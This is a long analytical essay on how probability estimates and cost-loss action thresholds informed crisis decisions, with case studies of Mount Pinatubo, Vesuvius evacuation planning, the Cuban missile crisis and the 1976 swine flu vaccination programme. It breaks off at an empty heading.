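# Acting on probability estimates during a crisis: historical cases and protocols for AI incidents

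## What a probability estimate can do in a crisis, and how to tell whether it did

In a crisis, a probability estimate is a number someone puts on the chance of a bad outcome while there is still time to act. Governments and their advisers have made such estimates for nuclear war, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and asteroid strikes, mostly on thin evidence and against a deadline. AI companies face a similar problem when one of their systems does something dangerous and they have hours or days to respond. A good estimate can help decision-makers choose what to do, but it can also be included in a briefing without affecting the decision.

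On 17 May 1991, volcanologists at Mount Pinatubo, a long-quiet volcano in the Philippines, showed the head of civil defence and the commanders of a nearby American air base a branching diagram of possible events, with a percentage on every branch. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues, who were there, recall in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* that the officials seemed to understand it. The scientists do not know "how (or whether)" anyone used it afterwards, so the percentages may have had no effect. Fifteen years earlier, US health officials had asked David Mathews, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, to back vaccinating the whole country against a new swine flu. Mathews asked one of them, James Dickson, "What's the probability?" Dickson answered, "Unknown." He later told Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who record the exchange in *Cooper Endorses*, a chapter of their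 history of the affair, that the look on Mathews's face left no doubt the programme would go ahead. Although Dickson gave no number, his answer helped to launch a plan for some 200 million doses of vaccine.

### Turning a belief into a number

The percentages on the Pinatubo diagram were subjective probabilities. Nobody had watched Pinatubo erupt before, so they did not come from counting past eruptions. A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something is or will be the case, whether or not the belief is based on observed frequencies. Two advisers with the same information can therefore hold different subjective probabilities.

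Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use a hypothetical bet to show that even a vague belief based on weak evidence can be expressed as a probability. An analyst is asked whether a certain foreign leader will fall by the end of the year and is offered a choice of two bets with the same prize. The first wins if the leader falls, and the second wins if an experimenter draws a red marble from an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 70 black. An analyst who prefers the urn thinks the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 per cent, while one who prefers to bet on the leader's fall thinks it is at least 30 per cent. The experimenter then changes the mix of marbles and asks again until the analyst has no preference between the bets. The share of red marbles at that point is the analyst's probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser are not suggesting that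 intelligence agencies run such bets.

A probability estimate alone does not show how good the evidence behind it is. Someone who has studied a coin may put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, and someone who has never heard of a country may give the same figure for an event there. American intelligence reports therefore state confidence separately, as low, medium or high, according to the scope and quality of the information. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that in practice people constantly conflate probability with confidence.

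Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that when a choice cannot wait, confidence in an estimate should make no difference. Suppose a gambler must draw from one of two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red and the other with 80, and cannot tell which is which. The chance of drawing red is 60 per cent, and the gambler should treat the bet like a draw from a single urn with 60 red marbles. By the same reasoning, an adviser who says "between 40 and 80 per cent", without hinting which end is likelier, is giving an estimate of 60 per cent. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that most people instead prefer known odds and will often pay extra for them. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this inconsistent. Someone who would pay extra to bet on either red or black from an urn known to hold half of each, rather than from an urn with an unknown mix, is acting as if both colours had less than an even chance in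 the unknown urn. Confidence starts to matter when the decision-maker can wait for more evidence, and it then depends on how far the estimate is likely to move, which they call its responsiveness.

Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, said in a radio interview (WUSF, *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words*) that a figure like 67 per cent sounds as though analysts know what is going to happen, when they don't. The Pinatubo team had the same misgiving about its own diagram. This is a real drawback. *Reflections*, a later chapter of the swine flu history, gives the best argument for using numbers anyway, which is that a person who states a number exposes a judgment to comparison, and when two people state different numbers, each has to work out the reasons. This helps even if nobody believes the estimates are accurate to the percentage point.

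Many probability estimates in a crisis are conditional, meaning they give the chance of one event if another happens first. The Pinatubo diagram was a chain of such estimates. One branch gave the chance that rising magma would lead to an eruption, a later one the chance that an eruption would be large, and another the chance that clouds of hot ash from a large eruption would reach a particular town. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of the final outcome. With invented figures of 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the chance of the ash reaching the town is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

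The conditions attached to an estimate are easily lost when people repeat it. Someone who quotes the last 50 per cent as the chance of disaster overstates the risk fivefold. Something similar happened in 1976, when Mathews's note to the budget director treated the new flu's spread and severity as one thing, dropped the uncertainty, and projected a million American deaths. An adviser who gave the flu a 2 per cent chance of spreading, and a 2 per cent chance of being as deadly as the 1918 strain if it spread, was putting the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 2,500.

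### When a small probability justifies a costly step

A probability alone is not enough to decide what to do. Decision-makers also need something to compare it with, and the simplest option comes from weather forecasting. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the idea to a 1922 paper by Ångström.

Suppose that protection costs C, and that an unprotected person loses L if the bad event occurs. The event has probability p. Someone who acts pays C whatever happens. Someone who does nothing pays L with probability p and nothing otherwise, which averages out at p × L. Acting is cheaper when C is less than p × L, and dividing both sides by L gives the rule:

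act when p > C/L

The ratio C/L is the action threshold, the probability above which an action is worth its cost. Richardson lists some thresholds that researchers have calculated for real businesses: about 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A road crew with a threshold of 0.125 should grit whenever the chance of ice is greater than one in eight. Because the threshold depends on each user's own costs and losses, an orchard owner can be right to act on a 10 per cent forecast when a gritting crew would be right not to.

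The rule assumes that protection works completely. Often it doesn't. If acting prevents only a fraction e of the loss, then the person who acts pays C and still expects to lose p × (1 − e) × L. Set that against p × L for doing nothing, and the terms cancel to leave:

act when p > C/(eL)

The less an action achieves, the more probable the danger has to be before the action pays.

Marzocchi and Woo (2009), in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, applied this to the towns around Mount Vesuvius. They put the economic cost of a three-month evacuation at about 8,000 euros per person. They based the value of a life on what the authorities were already willing to pay. A public scheme offered families 30,000 euros, roughly 8,600 euros per person, to move out of the danger zone and so avoid a chance of about 1 in 100 of dying in an eruption. That implies about 860,000 euros per life, which they rounded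 down to 800,000. They also needed the share of residents whose lives the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted. Simulations suggested that a single pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas and ash, would cover 10 to 20 per cent of the surrounding area, and they used 10 per cent.

For a town of 100,000 people, those figures put the cost of evacuation at 800 million euros. If the flow comes, evacuation saves 10,000 lives, valued at 8 billion euros. The threshold probability is therefore 800 million divided by 8 billion, or 10 per cent. At a probability of 20 per cent, evacuation saves an average of 2,000 lives, valued at 1.6 billion euros, which is twice its cost. At 5 per cent, it saves an average of 500 lives, valued at 400 million euros, which is half its cost.

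Evacuating the town can therefore be the right choice even when the volcano will probably stay quiet. An authority that ordered people out every time the chance reached exactly 10 per cent would see no eruption nine times in ten, and would still have chosen correctly. Scientists find this hard to accept. In two large eruption exercises, near Naples and Auckland, Marzocchi and Woo noticed that some volcanologists wanted to wait until the probability was reasonably high before calling for an evacuation. A resident may find a 5 per cent chance intolerable even though it looks like weak evidence to a researcher.

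Thresholds can be much lower. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023) calculated four evacuation thresholds for Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people built on a volcanic field. These ranged from about 2 per cent, for a three-month evacuation and the lower of two values assigned to a life, to about 0.3 per cent, for a one-month evacuation and the higher value. Much of the difference from the Vesuvius figure arises because the thresholds refer to different events. The Auckland thresholds refer to the chance that an eruption strikes a given spot, while the Vesuvius threshold refers to the chance of a flow that would miss most of the people in the zone. If that flow were certain to hit everyone, the Vesuvius threshold would drop to 1 per cent. Decision-makers should therefore check that a probability and a threshold refer to the same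 event before comparing them.

Wild and colleagues point out that the formula omits the stress of displacement and losses that spread through industry and supply chains, all of which would raise the threshold. Marzocchi and Woo add the credibility that scientists lose after a false alarm, for which they recommend public education, which seems optimistic. The inputs are also open to dispute. If Marzocchi and Woo had taken 20 per cent as the share of residents saved, the Vesuvius threshold would have halved. Richardson's own caveats are more fundamental. The model assumes that every consequence has a numerical value and that the decision-maker cares only about average expense over many occasions, whereas a president in a crisis has only one. It also works best with forecasts that someone has checked against outcomes and corrected, and the president has no track record from which to make such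 corrections.

These objections count against treating the threshold as precise much more than against using it as a rough guide. If the threshold is near 2 per cent and a sober adviser estimates 20, both figures can be far off without changing the choice. But an adviser who shifts the probability up or down to be on the safe side spoils the comparison. Friedman and Zeckhauser insist that caution belongs in how outcomes are weighed, where C and L already express it.

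### What words lose

Most crisis advice expresses probabilities in words. *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent, is the classic account of the trouble this causes. Kent sat on the CIA's Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the government's most important intelligence judgments. In March 1951, one of these judgments concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind. Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

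Kent then asked the other members of the Board, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant by it. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest scattered in between. If a government's threshold for some precaution was one in two, whether it took that precaution would have depended on which member's reading it used.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to fix the meanings.

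| Phrase | Probability | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

They also wanted to reserve the word "possible" for things to which nobody could give odds, and to ban adjectives in front of it. Some colleagues laughed. Others, whom Kent called the poets, held that language about human affairs could only convey a general sense, and that his scheme gave it false precision. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for what he called a guerrilla strategy. Twenty-five years after the Yugoslav estimate, Mathews received a memorandum that used the words "strong possibility" for the chance of a pandemic. Members of the expert committee behind it told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had had in mind chances like 2 or 20 per cent.

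Even a fixed vocabulary is least precise at low probabilities, where precision matters most in a crisis. "Almost certainly not" covers both sides of the 10 per cent threshold at Vesuvius, and most of the Auckland thresholds are below the lowest probability in the table. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same criticism of "remote", the lowest term on a later official scale, which could mean one in ten or one in a million. When L is enormous, that difference determines whether to evacuate a city. Psychologists have since run experiments on how people interpret such words and numbers.

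### Three questions and four findings

We can tell whether a probability estimate affected a decision in a crisis by asking whether someone stated it before the decision, whether the decision-maker had it, and whether a different estimate would have led to a different decision.

A number that passes the first question is a real-time estimate, meaning that someone said it or wrote it down before making the choice it bears on. The second question identifies estimates that played no part in the decision. *Reflections* reports that some scientists involved in the swine flu decision estimated the chances of an epidemic and its severity, but they did so as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper, and no decision-maker was waiting for the result.

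The third question is the hardest to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. The best evidence is a threshold that the decision-maker set in advance. Failing that, an explanation of what probability would have been enough helps. In *Cooper Endorses*, Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that "unknown" had to mean at least more than zero, and that this was enough to justify acting, because no politician could face the voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had been only 2 or 5 per cent. By his own account, his threshold was close to zero, so estimates of 2 per cent and 20 per cent would have led to the same programme. At Pinatubo, the answer to the first two questions is clearly yes, but the third has no firm answer.

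Estimates fall into four categories. An estimate changed the choice if the decision-maker had it in time and would have acted differently on a different number. It justified the choice if it arrived in time but only gave reasons for a course the decision-maker had already settled on. It was set aside if the decision-maker relied on other considerations or if advisers never passed it on. It was retrospective if people produced it afterwards to describe how risky things had felt. One episode can include several estimates in different categories, and for some estimates too little evidence survives to tell which category applies.

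That evidence needs care, because many of the best-known figures come from memoirs and journalists' reconstructions. Committee members gave the 2 and 20 per cent figures for 1976 after the programme had failed, as recollections of what they had thought earlier. The estimates that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in 2011 range from 30 to 95 per cent, and Friedman and Zeckhauser took all of them from books by reporters. A diagram that officials saw on a known date is much better evidence than a recollection, since people who know the outcome may remember the odds differently. President Obama reportedly concluded before the Abbottabad raid that the chance was about 50-50. On television a week after the raid, when he knew that bin Laden had been there, he called it "a 55-45 situation", according to WUSF's transcript.

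## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. The missiles could reach the central United States. President John F. Kennedy learned of them on 16 October and spent six days debating his response in secret with a group of advisers known as ExComm. On 22 October he demanded on television that the Soviet Union remove the missiles, and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more from arriving. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove them on 28 October, in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. President Biden compared the nuclear danger of 2022 to this crisis.

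### Where Kennedy's odds come from

Kennedy put the odds of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The quotation comes from *Kennedy* (p. 705), which Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter and special counsel, published in 1965, after the president's death. Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor who studies nuclear risk, cites that page in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022). In an earlier chapter, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he writes that Kennedy arrived at the figure "later". So does Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Neither gives a date or occasion for the remark or says who heard it, and Sorensen is the only witness either of them cites.

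Hellman and Blanton also disagree about whether Kennedy was giving odds on war or, as Blanton writes, on nuclear war. Blanton gives only the "one in three" part of the estimate. A 2007 Harvard Gazette article credited the figure to "historians" looking back rather than to Kennedy.

On this evidence, the most famous probability of the crisis is a retrospective estimate, so it cannot explain why Kennedy chose the quarantine. He may well have felt the odds were similar at the time, but the figure is weak evidence that he did.

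Sorensen also had a stake in how the crisis was remembered. Blanton reports that Sorensen later admitted to cutting references to the Turkish deal from Robert Kennedy's diary while editing it into the memoir *Thirteen Days*. The historian Barton Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* places Sorensen's book among the uncritical early accounts that turned the crisis into a personal triumph, which long odds would make more impressive. This is a reason not to rely on the remark, though it doesn't suggest that Sorensen invented it.

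### The odds that advisers gave at the time

In the meetings, people mostly compared risks without measuring them. On 16 October Kennedy said on tape that if the United States did nothing after warning the Soviets off, "then I think our risks increase". The same day the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, favoured an attack, relying on an assumption rather than a probability. According to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, they presumed that the Soviets would not start a nuclear war.

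The fullest record of the argument is the *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), which covers the afternoon of 20 October and is held by the JFK Library. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the missiles were less likely to hit the United States if American planes attacked them than if they were left in place. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, thought there was a "high" probability that an air strike would lead to an invasion. He expected a major Soviet response, after which events could escalate to general war. An intelligence estimate issued that day predicted that the Soviets would not use force to push ships through a blockade.

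Taylor told the meeting that he did not share McNamara's fear of nuclear retaliation. The two men gave opposite advice because they held different beliefs about how likely retaliation was, but neither gave a figure. Kennedy therefore could not tell whether their estimates were as far apart as those of Kent's colleagues over "serious possibility", or were quite close, with the two men differing only in their willingness to run the risk.

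### How many missiles an air strike would destroy

Advisers did put a percentage on the military result of a strike. On the morning of 21 October, General Walter Sweeney, head of the Air Force's Tactical Air Command, briefed Kennedy on a plan for some 350 sorties against the missile launchers and the defences around them. Sweeney was certain that the strike would be "successful", although he did not expect it to destroy every missile the Americans had found. Taylor said the best the military could offer was to destroy "90% of the known missiles".

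According to McNamara's record of the meeting, *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), published by Teaching American History, American intelligence assumed that there were about 48 missiles on the island and had located about 30. Destroying 90 per cent of the known missiles, Taylor's figure, would eliminate 27, a little over half of the total. The strike would leave 21 missiles, including 18 that nobody had found.

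John McCone, the director of the CIA, attended the same meeting but recorded the estimate differently. His *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (1962) has McNamara and Taylor telling Kennedy that they could not be absolutely sure of destroying all the missiles, and indicating "a 90 per cent probability". In this version, 90 per cent is the chance of destroying every missile rather than the share of missiles destroyed, which makes a strike look far more attractive. If each of the 30 known missiles independently had a 90 per cent chance of being hit, the chance of hitting all 30 would be only about 4 per cent (0.9 to the power of 30). The figure came up a third time when the Joint Chiefs met at one o'clock that afternoon. In the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, General Curtis LeMay, the head of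 the Air Force, answers a question about the chances "of getting the known targets" with "90 percent", which could have either meaning.

Kennedy had largely settled on a blockade before he heard Sweeney's 90 per cent estimate, which then served to justify the choice. *Handwritten notes of meeting made by McCone, October 19* already list a limited blockade as the president's "tentative decision". According to the National Security Council minutes, Kennedy said on 20 October that he was ready to go ahead with it. Sweeney briefed him the next morning, and Kennedy still did not rule out an air strike. He ordered the Air Force to be ready to carry one out from Monday onwards. The popular story that the estimate was the turning point is a plausible account of how a president might think, but these dates don't support it. In a recollection published by Time, one of the participants writes that Kennedy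 asked Sweeney whether he could be certain of destroying all the missiles. Sweeney replied that "one or two or five" might be left, and the participant says he knew "at that moment" that Kennedy would choose a quarantine.

On the first day, McNamara, Taylor and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, already expected that bombing would probably miss some missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. McNamara told the meeting of 20 October that a strike would destroy two-thirds of the missiles "at best". If any number helped to move Kennedy away from a strike, it was more likely this one, because he heard it before he committed himself.

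Even so, a higher figure would probably not have changed Kennedy's mind. He expected any air strike to bring a major Soviet response, such as a blockade of West Berlin, regardless of how many missiles survived. His brother Robert, the attorney general, objected that a surprise attack would be another Pearl Harbor. Kennedy's own stated reason, on 20 October, was that if the blockade of Cuba began on Sunday, the United States would know by Monday or Tuesday whether work on the missiles had stopped, and could choose its next move accordingly. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, his estimate was responsive, meaning that a short wait was likely to change it substantially. He thought that he could still order a strike afterwards, but Taylor disagreed because he expected the Soviets to camouflage the missiles once they knew that the Americans had seen them.

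### The choices of 27 October

The crisis continued after the blockade began. On Saturday 27 October Khrushchev publicly demanded that the United States take its missiles out of Turkey. In a private letter the day before, he had seemed to ask for less. An American U-2 spy plane got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Then a Soviet anti-aircraft missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson.

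Four days before Anderson was shot down, Hellman writes, Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if a missile brought down a U-2, American planes would attack the site that fired it. This was a trigger in the full sense, an observation agreed in advance that was supposed to set off a specific action. Kennedy did not act on it, which infuriated the military. Hellman suggests that he may have seen that killing Soviet soldiers would put Khrushchev under the same pressure to retaliate that Kennedy himself faced. The case is awkward for anyone who wants agreed triggers to bind decision-makers, because Kennedy's restraint looks wiser than the plan.

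That same day Kennedy sent his brother Robert to warn the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that if the Soviets did not remove the bases, "we would remove them", according to Robert's memoir, quoted in The New York Review of Books. Robert also offered to withdraw the American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets removed the bases and kept the arrangement secret. According to Bernstein, only about half of Kennedy's top advisers knew of it.

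Both decisions are what one would expect from a president who thought war was getting closer. Robert Kennedy recalled expecting "a military confrontation by Tuesday". McNamara wrote in 1986 that he had feared he might not live to see another Saturday night. These are also recollections, and there is no record of anyone giving the president a revised probability that day.

Kennedy's failure to retaliate for the downing of the U-2 is better evidence that fear of war affected his decisions than his offer to remove the missiles from Turkey. A growing fear of war may explain why he made the offer on 27 October, but he had already accepted on 20 October that the United States would at some point have to say it was willing to remove the missiles if the Soviets raised the issue. When he did not retaliate for the U-2, he abandoned a course he had approved only four days earlier, and fear of escalation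 is the simplest explanation. It is impossible to know what probability of escalation was enough to change his mind.

### How large was the risk?

People who attended the same meetings later gave very different estimates of the risk of nuclear war. C. Douglas Dillon, the treasury secretary, said that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance at one in 100. He added that even a very small risk of nuclear war could be "much too large for comfort", which is the threshold rule from the previous section.

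Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates may differ partly because they refer to different events. Kennedy's one in three for war and Bundy's one in 100 for nuclear war are consistent if a war had about a 3 per cent chance of going nuclear. That figure was perhaps arguable given what Washington knew in 1962, but it became very hard to believe in 1992, when former Soviet officials disclosed that their forces in Cuba had held short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. The Harvard Gazette reports that Soviet field commanders had the authority to fire them without further orders from Moscow. McNamara concluded that Soviet forces would "almost surely" have used nuclear weapons against an American landing, and that the United States would have had to respond with its own.

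Bundy explained his reasons to the Los Angeles Times in *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, shortly before his seventieth birthday in 1989. He thought the risk had been fairly small because Kennedy and Khrushchev were both painfully aware of what a nuclear exchange would do. This is a good argument that neither leader was likely to start a nuclear war on purpose. It is much weaker for a war started by someone further down the chain of command, and the most alarming evidence about that risk emerged after Bundy gave his estimate.

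The worst example came to light forty years after the crisis. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near the quarantine line to surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain was exhausted, mistook the charges for real ones and thought a world war might already have begun. He ordered his men to arm the torpedo before another officer persuaded him not to use it.

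Hellman bases his own estimate largely on this incident. If the crew member's story is true, he thinks it not unreasonable to put the chance that the captain would have fired at around 25 per cent, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon. He puts the chance that a crisis like 1962's would end in full-scale nuclear war at more than 10 per cent, and says that the submarine incident alone justifies this. That would require a fired torpedo to have at least a 40 per cent chance of leading to all-out war, because 0.25 × 0.4 is 0.1. Hellman doesn't spell out this second step, though his estimate depends on it as much as on the first. He also believes that humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten such crises. At exactly 10 per cent per crisis, the chance of surviving ten is about 35 per cent, so he seems to have in mind a figure closer to 20 per cent per crisis.

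His numbers are rough, as he admits, and the 25 per cent rests on two men and one contested story. I still think his approach is better than Bundy's in at least one respect, because it follows a particular route to disaster.

 Bundy's reasoning covers only the routes that run through two cautious leaders.

Historians who stress luck make the same point. Daniel Ellsberg mentions an estimate of one in ten by Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defence. In a passage reproduced in *Ellsberg on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he argues that the risk on 27 October was higher, because it depended on the decision of one man in a submarine and on the poor aim of Cuban gunners. Martin Sherwin, in *Gambling with Armageddon*, rejects the idea that ExComm's wise counsel averted disaster. Bernstein found that nobody in ExComm dwelled on the likelihood of a catastrophic error. McNamara did worry about "a panicky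 Russian second lieutenant" launching a missile without orders, according to The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 55*, but such worries did not enter the group's planning.

Kennedy could have learned some of what he didn't know. Documents released by the National Security Archive (2012) show that American intelligence had spotted at least one short-range launcher in Cuba that could fire nuclear weapons. Other mistakes made the Soviets look more dangerous than they were. Washington thought they had about 75 intercontinental missiles, when the true number was probably between 20 and 44. Missing facts can therefore make a leader's estimate of the danger too high or too low, although in 1962 the most serious ones meant that the danger was greater than it seemed. Kennedy's own estimate of one in three didn't account for the armed submarine, so if it was about right, that was partly by chance.

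### Could Kennedy have defended the quarantine at one in three?

Richard Walton, in *Cold War and Counterrevolution* (1972), accused Kennedy of having "consciously risked nuclear catastrophe" without sufficient reason. The famous odds strengthen the charge. If Kennedy believed that a blockade carried a one in three chance of war, and ordered it anyway over missiles that he did not think altered the military balance, he would seem to have been reckless.

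Kennedy gave the one in three figure later, so it is not proof of what he believed when he ordered the quarantine. Even if he did believe it then, the quarantine was a mistake only if some other course was safer. Kennedy thought that an air strike was more dangerous, and he told a group of congressmen that an invasion would be "one hell of a gamble". He also thought that doing nothing would increase the risks. If he was right, the quarantine was the least bad option even at those odds. Later evidence supports his view of an invasion, which the Soviet battlefield weapons would have made far deadlier than he knew. But it weakens the case for the quarantine, which brought American destroyers into contact with nuclear-armed submarines.

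The reply is weaker against a fourth option, which was to try private diplomacy first. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, urged Kennedy to do this on 18 October, because the tougher measures would still be available if it failed. Kennedy met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that day and did not mention the missiles. Walton adds that Cuba's president had told the United Nations ten days earlier that his country would not need its weapons if the United States proved it would not attack. The eventual settlement included a US pledge not to invade Cuba.

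Suppose that the private approach Bohlen advised had a one in four chance of success and carried no danger of its own. Three times in four, Kennedy would still have ended up ordering the quarantine, a few days late. He would therefore have had grounds to reject Bohlen's advice as too risky only if he believed that the delay would raise the risk of war under the quarantine from 33 per cent to more than 44 per cent.

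Kennedy had reasons to fear delay, since more missiles were becoming operational, he expected about fifty by mid-December, and a warning would have given the Soviets time to hide them. Khrushchev might also have conceded nothing without the pressure of a naval quarantine. But Kennedy, McNamara and Bundy had agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States, so it is hard to see how a few days' delay could have raised the chance of war by eleven percentage points. At odds of one in three, Kennedy could have defended choosing the quarantine over an air strike, but defending it as a first step before a private approach would have required an argument about the dangers of delay that his advisers never properly tested.

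## Two pandemic warnings: the United States in 1976 and Britain in 2020

In February 1976 American scientists found an unfamiliar influenza virus in soldiers at a single army camp. Less than six weeks later President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country against a pandemic (an epidemic that spreads around the world), but no pandemic followed. In January 2020 British scientists were watching a new coronavirus spread in China. It caused a pandemic, and the British government was slow to prepare. In both countries, advisers warned the head of government of a disaster without giving a numerical probability.

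*The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) is the official study of the American decision. Neustadt and Fineberg wrote it for Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977 and wanted lessons for the next decision of this kind. They sought at least three accounts of any event that several people had witnessed.

### An outbreak at one army camp

Many recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill in January 1976, and one died after an overnight hike. The Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, found swine flu in the dead man and three others. *The Swine Flu Affair* explains in its early chapters why this alarmed the agency's scientists. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to be immune. It was also related to the virus they blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 500,000 Americans. Many specialists already expected a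 pandemic soon. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the most respected, had just argued in the New York Times that pandemics came every eleven years, based on only three dates (1946, 1957 and 1968).

But the virus did not seem to have spread beyond Fort Dix. By March investigators had confirmed 13 cases there, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. Six weeks of searching had found no other outbreak in nearby towns, other army camps or foreign countries. This was some evidence against a pandemic, although Walter Dowdle, the CDC's laboratory chief, pointed out that six weeks was a short time. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* therefore goes too far in stating that no evidence at that point suggested that a pandemic would or would not occur.

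On 10 March the CDC's vaccine advisory committee met under David Sencer, the agency's director. It agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should make enough vaccine for everyone. Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others later recalled putting the probability at 2 to 20 per cent, but nobody compared figures at the meeting. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. He wanted that point defined by both the spread of the disease and the progress of the preparations. A New York Times reporter who was present recalled that nobody answered him.

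### "Go or no go"

Within three days Sencer had turned the committee's consensus into a nine-page memorandum meant for the White House. He wrote that the situation was "go or no go" and asked for $134 million to vaccinate 213 million people in three months. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in chicken eggs and needed a decision within two weeks to secure the supply, so Sencer tied the decision to vaccinate to the same deadline. One of his arguments against doing nothing was that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. Here he compared how bad two mistakes would be without considering how likely each was.

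Ford reviewed the plan on 22 March, in a meeting that Neustadt and Fineberg describe in the chapter *Ford Announces*. Advisers told him that he could not win politically, because a false alarm would leave people with sore arms for nothing and no effort would seem enough in a real pandemic. One adviser feared that someone would leak Sencer's memorandum if Ford rejected it. Ford heard, as his health secretary had, that a pandemic was possible and that its probability was "unknown".

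Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, refused to give a number, although he once offered "one to 99". He may have meant odds, which would put the chance at 1 per cent, lower than most of the committee's private estimates. He may instead have meant a range from 1 to 99 per cent, which would have given Ford no useful information.

Ford wanted to hear from the scientists himself, so on 24 March he gathered a group of them in the Cabinet Room, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the inventors of the two polio vaccines. Alexander was absent because nobody had put him on the guest list. Ford asked for a show of hands on whether to go ahead, and everyone raised a hand. Nobody spoke when he asked for objections. He offered to hear any doubts privately in the Oval Office, then announced the programme that afternoon with Salk and Sabin beside him. One of the experts later regretted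 not telling Ford that vaccination should wait until the threat was clearly real.

A show of hands was a poor way for Ford to find out what he wanted to know, because a scientist who put the chance of a pandemic at 2 per cent and another who put it at 20 could both raise a hand for the programme. Many of those present also thought the meeting was staged. Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak.

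Vaccinations began on 1 October, after disputes over children's doses and over who would pay if the vaccine harmed people. On 16 December officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* says preliminary figures suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common in vaccinated people. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by then, and nobody ever found the virus outside Fort Dix.

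### What the scientists' odds implied

Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) did get numerical estimates of the danger from experts. They used the Delphi technique, which collects estimates from experts individually instead of asking a committee for a joint opinion. Some of the scientists involved in the swine flu decision took part anonymously, a few weeks after the March committee meeting. The estimates came too late for Ford's announcement, but they existed while he could still have changed the plan. The paper appeared on 30 September, the day before mass vaccination began.

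Schoenbaum and his colleagues calculated that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion without preventive measures, about half of it among people at high risk. They assumed that buying and giving the vaccine would each cost 50 cents per person in the target group. With a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic, offering the vaccine to everyone did not produce the greatest net benefit. A programme for adults aged 25 and over was worth its cost if more than 59 per cent accepted the vaccine. *From jurisdiction to veridiction*, a history of economic analysis in American vaccination policy, credits them with asking what would have to be true for universal vaccination to be justified. Most earlier studies were meant to show that existing programmes were worth the money.

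A rough version of the threshold rule shows why the committee's private odds mattered. Vaccinating 213 million people at a dollar each would cost $213 million. Dividing that by the $6 billion loss gives a threshold of about 3.5 per cent, if everyone accepts the vaccine and it works perfectly. If it prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would be about 7 per cent. The members' private estimates fell on both sides of either threshold. Although they voted for the same plan, a member who accepted these costs and put the odds at 2 per cent should have opposed universal vaccination, while one who put them at 20 per cent should have supported it.

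Ford also had no stated estimate to revise. By July no further cases had appeared, which should have lowered anyone's estimate of the chance of a pandemic. Neustadt and Fineberg write in *Reflections* that "Ford was stuck," because Cooper was still telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

### What evidence would make us change course?

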